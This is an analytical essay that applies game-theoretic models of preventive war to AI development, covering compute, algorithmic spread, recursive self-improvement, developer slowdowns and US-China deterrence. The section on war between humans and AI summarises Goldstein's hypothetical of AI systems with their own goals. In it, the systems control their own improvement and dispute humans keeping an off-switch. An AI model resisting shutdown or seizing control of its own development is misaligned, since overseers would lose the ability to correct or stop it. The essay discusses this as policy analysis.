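Greater patience can make cheating more attractive to T. In many repeated games, patient players cooperate because cheating brings a quick gain and a lasting loss, but here the gain lasts too. T pays 0.1 once for a programme with a one-in-ten chance of bringing it an extra 0.5 a year for ever. With δ = 0.5, that increase is worth 0.5 today, so the chance of it is worth 0.05 and T refrains without any concession. With δ = 0.9, the increase is worth 4.5 and the chance of it is worth 0.45, so D has to offer T a concession not to try.

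In Debs and Monteiro's Corollary 2, war becomes possible under a wider range of conditions when an attack disarms T for longer (a higher N), because attacking becomes more attractive relative to making concessions. But where war was already possible, it becomes less likely, and a larger share of the wars are mistaken.

Lowering the cost of preventive war has the same effect in the two-year example. Halving it, from 0.2 to 0.1, is much like doubling the number of years for which an attack disarms T. At p_s = 0.5, T then invests only 36% of the time and the probability of war falls to 64%, but 56% of the wars are mistaken. A state that can disarm its rivals at low cost and for a long time may therefore deter most of their programmes and still fight mainly against states that have none.

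### Programmes that advance in stages

In the models so far, an investment always succeeds on schedule unless D attacks. Real weapons programmes have delays and breakthroughs that nobody can predict. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) model a state that is working towards nuclear weapons and a rival that sees its efforts and progress imperfectly.

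In their appendix, Bas and Coe analyse a version in which T's programme has two stages. In each period the programme may move from the first stage to the second, or from the second to a finished bomb, and D sometimes learns which stage it has reached. D tolerates the first stage but attacks as soon as it discovers the second. Without a deal, T invests whenever it can.

D's best choice is less clear when it hears nothing. Suppose T has a 20% chance each year of reaching the second stage, and a 10% chance each year of finishing the bomb once it is there. D knows that T is in the first stage and then receives no news. By Bas and Coe's formula, D should put the chance that T has reached the second stage at 18% after one year, 43% after three and 59% after five. Even without new evidence, D may eventually become worried enough to attack.

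The lack of news is less alarming if the second stage is short. With a 10% chance of reaching it and a 30% chance of finishing from there, D's suspicion never rises above 26%, however long D waits. A programme that reached the second stage long ago would probably have produced a bomb by now, and in the model D always learns of a finished bomb.

Without a deal, D waits until the bomb seems imminent, and luck determines whether D discovers the second stage in time, T finishes first, or D attacks a programme that is still years from success. Such an attack is not a mistaken preventive war in the sense used for Debs and Monteiro's game, because D is wrong about T's progress but right that T is investing. Bas and Coe report that the historical record fits their model, since the progress of nuclear programmes and intelligence estimates of it explain how most of these confrontations developed and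 ended.

They also warn that delaying a rival's programme or monitoring it better may encourage proliferation. One likely reason is that D can wait longer when it expects more warning, which makes it safer for T to start. In Debs and Monteiro's game, better detection can also lead T to invest more often. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* lists sabotage and missile defence among measures that could backfire, and adds that a policy aimed at one state may encourage another.

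In a separate paper, Bas and Coe ask when the two states can agree to end the programme. They find that a deal is possible only if costly conflict would occur without one, because if T expected D to tolerate its bomb, it could take D's payment and carry on building. Deals are most likely when the programme is rudimentary or when D believes it is close to success.

D can threaten immediate conflict to enforce a late deal, but only sanctions to enforce an early one. Yet a late deal has to offer T more, and if T expects that better offer, it will refuse an early deal and continue its programme. D would like to rule out late deals in advance, but if D would still prefer a deal to war when the time came, T has no reason to believe that D would refuse one.

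### Making an attack less profitable

A state that cannot slow its rise may still be able to make itself a less attractive target. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, model a rising state that shares a market with a declining one and can choose whether to remove a trade barrier. Power shifts between the first and second periods whether or not the barrier is removed. Liu and Wen mainly use "war" to mean a trade war, although they think the model could apply to a military one.

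Suppose the market is worth 1 a year without the barrier, and therefore 10 in total with δ = 0.9. D would win a war with probability 0.6 now and 0.4 from next year on, and war would cost it 1. If T removes the barrier, attacking now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to D. In peace, D can get at most the whole market this year and 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 from next year on, which comes to 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so D attacks.

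Now suppose T keeps a barrier that halves the value of the market, and that a war this year would make the barrier permanent. Attacking is worth only 0.6 × 5 − 1 = 2 to D. If there is peace, T will remove the barrier next year, because by then the shift will be complete and D will no longer have a reason to prevent it. D can therefore expect at least 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from peace, even if it gets nothing this year. T loses half of one year's market but avoids a war in which it would have lost far more. With these numbers, the barrier has to cut the value of the market by about a quarter to keep the peace.

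This result depends heavily on the assumption that D could not remove the barrier after winning a war. If D could remove it a year after winning, attacking would be worth 0.6 × (0.5 + 9) − 1 = 4.7, and D would attack after all. Liu and Wen say that their results still hold if war only makes efficient trade much less likely. That condition is plausible when the barrier consists of the rising state's own laws and institutions, which a foreign government would find hard to reform.

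Liu and Wen use the model to explain why the United States started a trade war with China in 2018 rather than earlier. Before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, its trade barriers kept the shared market small, so the United States had less to gain by fighting over it. China then removed many of them, and trade grew much faster than either side had expected. The order of events fits the theory. But they also say that open trade accelerated China's rise, whereas in their model the barrier doesn't affect the shift in power. If trade did make China stronger, the old barriers may have kept the peace by slowing its rise.

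### The rising state's options

These strategies differ in how much a rising state needs from its rival. Keeping a trade barrier, as in Liu and Wen, requires no agreement and can work even when the rise is given. In Fearon's model, a state can also avoid war on its own by taking a little at a time, as long as no single gain makes it suddenly much stronger.

Chadefaux proposes that a rising state give up capabilities. This can prevent a war over a shift of any size, but only if the rival can see what the rising state has scrapped and how quickly it could rebuild. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a rising state whose programme can stay hidden can accept concessions in return for not arming, as long as its rival would lose less by making them than by attacking. According to Bas and Coe's work on deals, the rising state may get better terms if it first brings its programme close to success, but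 its rival may then attack before they reach an agreement.

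## Whether the growth of AI capability is given or chosen

Debs and Monteiro had weapons programmes in mind, which a government has to decide to start. AI, by contrast, improves as developers use more computing power, find better algorithms, and increasingly leave some of the research to AI itself. If AI shifts power between states, as many people expect it to between the United States and China, part of the shift will come from decisions a government could reverse, and part from changes no single government controls.

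### Data centres and chips

A company that wants more computing power has to order chips, find land and electricity, and secure funding, and it can delay or cancel at most of these steps. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that the computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, puts the number of chips dedicated to AI in the United States at more than five million.

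Outside investors provide most of the money because revenue covers only part of what the leading developers spend. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, the largest public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Growth at this rate constantly needs new money and would slow if investors lost confidence.

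Local opposition can also stop data centre projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 in the United States that were cancelled because of local resistance in the first three months of 2026. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion.

Computing power is the easiest part of AI growth to treat as chosen. A government that wanted to reassure a rival could refuse building permits for data centers or ration their electricity, much as the naval powers stopped building battleships in 1922.

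### Algorithms that spread

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. Cunningham and colleagues use one estimate that the amount needed falls by two thirds every year. A company chooses how many researchers to hire and how many experiments to run, so some of this progress is as much a choice as building a data centre.

But the progress spreads beyond whoever made it. Researchers publish and change jobs, spies can steal a model, and competitors can train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants stronger protection against theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A state that banned AI research at home would not stop it abroad, so for any one state much of this progress is given.

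Suppose a state has a tenth of the computing power that went into today's best model. If better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to match that model by two thirds a year, and the state gets the same improvements as everyone else, it can match the model in about two years.

It may take much longer, because many improvements work best at a large scale. By one estimate, the efficiency of small models improves only 1.5-fold a year, which would stretch the two years to almost six. Cunningham and colleagues also consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the available computing power, so capability eventually stops growing if nobody adds chips. The closer this extreme case is to the truth, the more a government can slow algorithmic progress by limiting chips, and the more of that progress counts as chosen.

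### AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to its own models. If this went far enough, an AI system could design and build its successor without human help, a process called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says this has not happened yet and is not inevitable.

AI already seems to be speeding up AI development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI explained much of the increase. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

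Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which does more research and finds still better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop could keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so the extra research would have to outweigh the extra difficulty.

In their calculation, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to their measure of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. The loop sustains itself only if those seven points triple research effort again, so each point must raise research productivity by roughly 15%.

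Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point actually adds about 9% to engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain, and if it was only twofold, each point added about 4%.

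The conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but it depends on uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a newer estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that is right and the other figures stay the same, each point needs to raise productivity by only about 7% for the loop to sustain itself, less than the 9% they estimate. The productivity gain from each point also appears to be rising. But research effort has probably grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, writing for METR (2026), call the calculation very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

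The growth of AI capability could still be chosen even if it came from a self-sustaining loop. The loop would no longer need additional chips, but it would still need the existing ones, which their owner could switch off. The growth would be given if the developer lost control of the system, or if nobody who could stop it was willing to.

Speed may matter more than automation. If AI research made several years of progress in a few months, D might notice the programme too late to stop it, and a chosen rise would then be as dangerous as a given one.

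### Developers who slow down

The best evidence that people choose the pace of AI is that some of them have slowed it. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, backed the proposal and promised to admit evaluators too.

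Two months later, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, for its next model. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, while the company improved its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei (2026) presents the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as a step towards legislation that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement.

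*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. The company has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026). But smaller-scale research continues, which will make up for some of the lost time.

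Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead. However, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if one pauses and the others carry on, the United States as a whole may lose very little of its lead.

The delay also was not a response to a foreign threat. Anthropic has shown that a developer can slow down when it wants to, but for deterrence to work, the threat of war would also have to make the developer, or its government, slow down.

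### Firms, governments and rivals

Private companies make most AI investments. Their managers answer to customers and shareholders, and would bear only a small part of a war's losses. If they alone decided, a foreign government's threats might have little effect on them, as on the generals and arms makers who profit from a programme even if D bombs it.

But governments can regulate companies, so whether American AI growth is chosen depends on whether the US government would restrain developers to avoid an attack. It has shown some interest in overseeing them. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended industry-wide steps similar to the evaluators he had proposed. The Trump administration had earlier taken a hands-off approach, and Cunningham and colleagues see its response to Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign that politics could slow AI down. But Alberto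 recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal and said that "whoever wins AI wins". This shows that he preferred speed to caution when nobody had threatened war. It is weaker evidence of whether he would accept a slower pace to avoid one.

China's reaction was hostile too. The Global Times, a state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Amodei himself thinks a complete pause is "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

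These reactions suggest that each side's pace depends on what it expects the other to do. That fits the definition of an endogenous shift, but here expectations encourage investment rather than deter it. In Debs and Monteiro's game, only T can invest, so relative power stays the same if T refrains. When both states can invest, a state that stops alone shifts power toward the other, so it may continue even if it would prefer that both stop.

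Each government then chooses its own AI growth, at least in part, but sees the other's as more or less given. Both could be wrong to see the other's growth that way, because each might slow down if it expected the other to do the same. But a model in which only one state invests cannot predict when both would slow down.

### When the investment earns money

Unlike a nuclear weapons programme, AI models bring in revenue from customers. This revenue lowers k, the net cost of investing, and programmes with a lower net cost are harder to deter.

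The following illustration extends the running example and does not come from Debs and Monteiro or from data on AI. The effect of the investment is still 0.45, and the programme still costs 0.1, but T now earns 0.08 from it, so k falls to 0.02. To keep the peace, D now has to detect 96% of programmes, up from 78%.

If D detects only half of T's investments, the probability of war rises from 69% to 94%. T invests as often as before, but D has to attack far more often when it sees nothing, because a cheap programme tempts T even when the chance of success is small.

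At k = 0, war is certain in the model if D has even a 1% chance of missing a programme. If k is negative, T gains from investing even when D attacks, so it invests whatever D does. D then attacks even a programme it can observe perfectly. T's rise is effectively given again, and the commitment problem is enough to cause war.

This assumes that T keeps its earnings if D attacks. If an attack would instead destroy them along with the programme, T risks the full 0.1 for a chance of gaining 0.45 + 0.08, and D has to detect only 81% of programmes to deter it. Even if T could earn 0.3, three times the programme's cost, D could deter it by detecting 87%.

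| Earnings from the programme | Detection needed if T keeps them after an attack | Detection needed if an attack destroys them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 78% |
| 0.08 | 96% | 81% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 82% |
| 0.3 | T always invests | 87% |

AI probably lies between the two cases. A developer keeps what its customers have already paid, but most of the return investors hope for is still to come, and an attack on the data centres could eliminate much of it. Commercial motives therefore make deterrence harder, though perhaps by much less than the fall in k alone would imply.

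A government may also count benefits that don't appear in a company's accounts. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that AI chatbots are worth considerably more to their users than developers earn from them, which would make k lower for the state than for the company. But they also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. If the economic benefits grow, holding back will cost governments more.

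### What a rival can see

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need big buildings and a lot of power. The local campaigns against American data centres could succeed only because people knew about the projects in advance. A more secretive government could suppress such publicity, but it would still need the buildings and the electricity.

The purpose of a data centre is much harder to identify than that of a nuclear facility. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Vaynman and Volpe contrast AI with nuclear technology, which has observable infrastructure and relatively few uses. The civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical, so checking compliance with an agreement could require access to a state's economic and military secrets.

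The same chips can serve customers, run experiments or train a new model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing for the final training of models and most of the rest for experiments. A rival that knew OpenAI's total computing would still not know how close the company was to an important advance. Outsiders know about OpenAI's 100-fold shift towards coding by AI because the company announced it.

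Public releases may not be a reliable guide either. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, thinks research is unlikely to slow down but companies could choose to withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Even someone with access to a model may misjudge what it can do. Pruet and colleagues point out that many tasks a model cannot do with little reasoning become possible when it has enough computing power to reason for longer.

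Restraint can be as hard to observe as investment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or will see the new one. It still accepts that the company moved something, because Anthropic mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Such a disclosure resembles the costly signals that Fearon thought states needed to make their claims believable, although an American prospectus may not convince the Chinese government.

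Independent evaluators could make such claims more credible. But thezvi observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have not given evaluators full employee-like access, because they also want to protect their intellectual property. In the inspection models of Jelnov and colleagues, a state without a bomb may similarly refuse inspectors because it has other things to hide.

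Better security can make this problem worse. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers so that their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are harder to steal. This isolation probably also makes it harder for a foreign intelligence service to find out what the company is building.

For AI, a single value for signal quality is misleading, because D may detect nearly every large data centre and still miss half of the research programmes inside them. If the programmes are what change the balance of power, p_s is closer to 0.5 than to 1.

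### A visible investment with an unknown effect

In Debs and Monteiro's game, D may not know whether T is investing, but both states know how much stronger the investment would make T. The uncertainty about AI is almost the reverse, since the United States and China are known to be investing heavily but nobody knows how much military power will result.

Experts disagree widely about this. Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, would not let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He doubts that AGI could reliably find and destroy all of a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons, or defend perfectly against those that survived. If he is right, the investment may have a modest effect on a war between nuclear powers.

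Pruet and colleagues describe how AI could make the shift in power much larger. If AI sped up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, the technology would advance as far by 2040 as it otherwise would in a century. Nuclear submarines deter attack because they are hard to find, and navies plan to use the same boats for decades.

Uncertainty about an investment's effect does not cause war in the same way as a hidden investment. Suppose D can see T's programme, but the programme may either raise T's war payoff to 0.7 or leave it at 0.2. Attacking costs D 0.2 and saves D 0.45 if the programme would have worked, so D attacks if it thinks the chance of success is above 44%. Investing costs T 0.1, so T wants to invest if it thinks the chance of success is above 22% and expects D not to attack.

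If both put the chance at 30%, T invests and D tolerates the programme. If both put it at 60%, T refrains because it knows D would attack. There is no war in either case, even though neither state knows what the programme would achieve.

But if T puts the chance at 30%, D puts it at 60%, and T wrongly assumes D agrees, T invests and D attacks. To avoid this, the two states would need similar views of what the AI could do. Better surveillance of T's data centres would not prevent the attack, because D already knows about the programme.

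T may know more about this than D, because it can test its own models. But developers cannot always tell D what it needs to know. Pruet and colleagues interviewed national security experts, who were not confident that anyone could predict AI's effect on international security. Several thought the effect would depend less on the technology than on how well armed forces learned to use it, which D could not learn even from full access to T's models.

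## What a chosen AI build-up implies for war

Suppose an American company is about to build an AI system that would make the US armed forces much stronger. If nothing China did could affect this, China could only accept its decline or attack first, like D in the two-year example. If the US government would stop the project to avoid a war, China could stop it by threatening to attack, without having to fight. Much of the writing on AI and war relies on one of these assumptions without discussing the other, which helps explain why experts disagree about how dangerous a race for advanced AI would be.

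### A fast advance as a reason to attack

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that a state might start a war to stop a rival from acquiring an AI capability it finds intolerable. Such a capability might disable the attacker's nuclear deterrent, give the rival unstoppable cyber weapons, or make the rival's economy grow fast enough to change the balance of power completely. Brundage calls this a pre-emptive war, but it is preventive in the sense used here.

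He also thinks the usual reasons for expecting restraint are weaker for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union had years to work out ideas such as mutually assured destruction, and they put great effort into diplomacy and contacts between their armed forces. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, so a government might believe it had very little time to act.

The classic models support this fear if the technology is as powerful as Brundage supposes. They predict war when power shifts far enough in a single period, and an AI system that could disable a nuclear arsenal might cause such a shift almost at once.

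The scenario leaves open why the rival would keep working on a capability it expected to provoke an attack. Later in the chapter, Brundage treats AI development as something a threat could stop, suggesting that a coalition of states could threaten force against a state whose AI projects break agreed safety standards and endanger everyone else. He distinguishes this from a first strike because the standards would be well defined. This distinction is a good one because a threat can restrain a government only if the government knows what would provoke an attack and can avoid doing it.

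### War between humans and AI

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the same reasoning to AI systems that have their own goals, plan strategically and are about as powerful as humans. He expects their power to keep growing because AI performance improves predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly as models get larger, and AI systems may learn to improve themselves. Humans could therefore expect any deal with such systems to get worse over time, and either side might decide to strike first.

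Goldstein considers sudden jumps in power the most dangerous, citing Fearon's result that rational states can usually adjust to gradual shifts without fighting. But in a conflict with AI systems, humans, the declining side, control their rival's growth, at least to begin with. They buy the chips and run the training, so they can stop the rise without a war. Goldstein's remedy depends on this control, since he proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. The rise is given only if humans cannot agree on such limits, or if AI systems already control their own development.

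In that second case, Goldstein expects humans and AI to quarrel over whether AI may improve itself and whether humans may keep an off-switch. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift some power. This seems too pessimistic, because the same result about gradual shifts suggests that a series of small concessions could keep the peace. An off-switch is harder to compromise on because it is difficult to divide.

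War between humans and AI could also result from information problems. A score on a test of AI capabilities does not translate into a chance of winning a war, and there are no past wars of this kind to learn from. People may also be so sure that AI will always obey that they don't consider bargaining with it.

Goldstein doubts that such a war would stay limited. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3 and leaves the opponent with nothing. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies have often kept wars limited with the help of obvious dividing lines, such as a coast or the difference between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no territory or civilians, and their data centres may be in human cities.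 This is a good reason to expect such a war to be terrible, but not necessarily to expect it to happen, because the more destructive a war would be, the more both sides gain from a deal.

### Deterring a bid for dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat the build-up of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, as chosen. They describe a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. If every state expects this response, none should make the bid.

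This is close to Debs and Monteiro's Theorem 1, under which states do not start visible programmes that would provoke an attack. In a model from RAND, an American research organisation, states likewise choose the pace of AGI development, weighing the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks. Mutual assured AI malfunction would add sabotage to those risks.

For the threat to work, D has to notice T's bid in time, and T has to believe that D is willing and able to stop it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, examine the proposal and what it implies for AI policy. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher who had earlier criticised the idea with two colleagues, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without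 using nuclear weapons. It also argues that neither could probably know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war.

In the running example, suppose D sees the programme but an attack may fail to stop it. D loses 0.2 by attacking and saves 0.45 if the attack works, so it attacks if the chance of success is more than 44%. But T gives up the programme only if that chance is at least 78%, because below that, the chance that the programme survives is worth more to T than the 0.1 it invests. Between 44% and 78%, T goes ahead with the programme and D attacks, so they fight even though D can see the programme.

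If an attack without nuclear weapons would miss most of its targets, its chance of success is probably below 44%. D would then tolerate the build-up, and the threat of war would neither cause a war nor slow AI down. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, think sabotage would be relatively easy.

Poor intelligence weakens the threat as a deterrent, but it does not always stop a government from acting on suspicion, so the objection about intelligence is less reassuring than it sounds. In the original example, D often attacks when it has seen nothing, and the United States went to war with Iraq in 2003 on poor evidence.

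China may not want to stop an American project. Karl Mueller, in another chapter for Kreps and colleagues, points out that Beijing might prefer to let the United States develop AGI first and then copy it, expecting to put it to better use. It might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company. In the model, both beliefs would reduce the effect of the investment, so D might tolerate it for reasons unrelated to the cost of war.

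### Keeping a monopoly or preventing one

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AGI could tempt states into preventive war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes their four variables:

- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect
- how well the different ways of preventing it would work
- what each of these would cost
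- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including a conflict in which the rival makes excessive demands once it is stronger

The first three correspond closely to the effect of the investment, the reliability of an attack and the cost of preventive war in the running example. The fourth is an assumption of the model, in which a strong T always demands everything its strength allows. If D thought there was only a 40% chance of this, and that T would otherwise demand no more than before, D's expected loss from waiting would fall from 0.45 to 0.18. That is less than the 0.2 it would lose by attacking, so D would wait.

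According to Burdette and Demelash, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The danger is greater if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state to keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has more reason to think it can catch up.

They then consider three scenarios in which these pressures could lead to war. They conclude that war is unlikely, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. Another version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks in general.

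The classic model can produce the result that Burdette and Demelash report, even though a state about to face a rival with a monopoly seems more desperate than a state that holds the monopoly itself. Suppose war is worth 0.4 to each side when they are equal. If one side has a monopoly on AGI, war is worth 0.8 to that side and nothing to the other. Fighting destroys 0.2 in both cases.

First, suppose the states are equal but T is about to gain a monopoly. D does not attack, because war this year is worth 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.94 to D, while peace is worth 1.14. Peace is worth more because T is willing to give up nearly all of this year's prize to avoid a war.

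Now suppose D has the monopoly and T is about to catch up. War is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7 to D, and peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.54, so D attacks. T's war payoff rises by 0.4 in both cases, but here T has no AGI and would get nothing from fighting today, so it has no bargaining power to give up in return for peace. Debs makes this point about rising states that start from far behind.

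If T chooses whether to rise, and D can see its choice, the two cases no longer differ. The effect of T's programme is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 in both, more than the 0.2 lost in a war. D would therefore attack in both cases, so T would not start a programme in either. A monopoly would then have to make war more likely in some other way. For example, a state that already has AGI may expect to lose less by fighting, and it has seen what AGI can do while its rival still has to guess. But a credible threat from such a state should also deter a visible challenger more effectively.

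To reduce the danger, Burdette and Demelash suggest making AI infrastructure harder to attack, for instance by dispersing and hardening data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also prefer resilience to either winning the race or slowing it down. This is good advice if T's rise is given, because D gains nothing from an attack that cannot stop the rise.

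If T's rise is chosen, the advice is riskier. When an attack has a 90% chance of success, T does not start the programme. If hardening reduces that chance to 60%, T starts the programme and D attacks it. D lets T build in peace only when the chance falls below 44%. A state that hardens its data centres slowly could therefore pass through a period in which it feels safe enough to build but its rival still thinks an attack is worthwhile.

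Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a different dilemma in these findings, because explaining to leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack. This is true if the shift in power is given. But if it is chosen and visible, and both governments come to take AI equally seriously, the investing state will also understand why its rival might attack, which gives it a reason to stop its build-up. The greater danger is that one government becomes convinced of AI's power before the other does.

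### When the rival has nuclear weapons

Fearon doubts that AGI would let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed rival because of how he thinks nuclear weapons changed war. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He considers a crisis between nuclear powers more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea is far poorer than the United States and has about 7% of its population, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. He thinks even explosive economic growth would not give a state with AGI much more power over such an opponent.

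Even with AGI, a disarming first strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right, with no realistic test beforehand. The defender could make the strike harder by using decoys or disconnecting its control systems from outside networks. If the attacker had a perfect missile defence, the defender could smuggle small nuclear weapons into the attacker's country or release them from ships near its ports.

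Fearon allows for some exceptions. AGI might help a state seize territory that its opponent does not consider vital, or help China disable American forces in the Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he worries more about individuals and small groups who could use AGI to make biological or chemical weapons.

T's nuclear weapons make an attack more damaging to D, while D's own limit how much T can gain from AI and so make an attack less necessary. For example, if AGI raised T's war payoff only from 0.2 to 0.3, the effect would be 0.09, which is less than the programme's cost of 0.1, so T would not consider the programme worthwhile for military purposes.

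T's nuclear weapons can be enough to prevent a war even if AI has as large an effect as before. In the running example, suppose the prospect of nuclear retaliation cuts the value of war to D this year, w_D(0), from 0.6 to 0.2, so the cost of preventive war rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Attacking is now worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.92 to D. Peace is worth 1.27 if T's rise is given, and tolerating the programme is worth 1.07 if T chooses to invest. D therefore prefers peace in both models, and T goes ahead with the build-up.

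The models still differ at intermediate values, as the table shows.

| Value of war to D this year | T's rise is given | T chooses and D always sees it | T chooses and D sees it half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | War | No build-up, no war | 69% chance of war |
| 0.45 | Build-up, no war | No build-up, no war | 75% chance of war |
| 0.2 | Build-up, no war | Build-up, no war | Build-up, no war |

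At 0.45, D would accept a rise that is given in return for this year's whole prize. When T chooses to invest, it won't concede that much, so D would rather attack than tolerate the programme. T therefore doesn't invest if D can see what it is doing.

The last column shows that raising the cost of war can increase the risk of war before eliminating it. When D detects only half of T's programmes, the probability of war rises gradually to about 78% as the cost of preventive war approaches 0.45, the effect of the investment. Once the cost exceeds the effect, D never attacks, however suspicious it is, so its intelligence no longer matters. If Fearon is right, the United States and China are well past that point.

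The example ends after two years, which weakens this argument. If T's advantage lasted for three years after this one, its effect would be about 1.22, twice the cost of the war. But the damage from a nuclear war would also last, so counting more years does not necessarily make an attack more attractive.

Another difficulty is that governments act on what they believe. Fearon may be right that AGI could not neutralise a nuclear arsenal, but Mueller and Brundage both point out that fear of such a breakthrough could still lead a state to attack. Fearon doubts that a leader would plan a first strike merely because it had become more likely to succeed. He thinks the greater danger is a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. An attack in such a crisis would be pre-emptive, and a decision years earlier not to invest in AI might have removed the reason for it.

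### Ambiguity and speed

In her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is the long period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union faced repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks a faster race could be safer if governments and companies can follow one another's progress, for example through published tests or the amount of computing power in use.

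Her emphasis on ambiguity fits Debs and Monteiro's model, in which war occurs only when a state is unsure about its rival's investment, but not the classic models, in which D can attack even when nothing is uncertain.

Kreps hopes that AGI would help governments foresee the consequences of their actions and understand how rivals might interpret them. This could well prevent some misunderstandings. But if both governments used AGI to predict a large shift in power that neither could stop, the side that expected to lose power would still have a reason to attack, and would see that reason more clearly.

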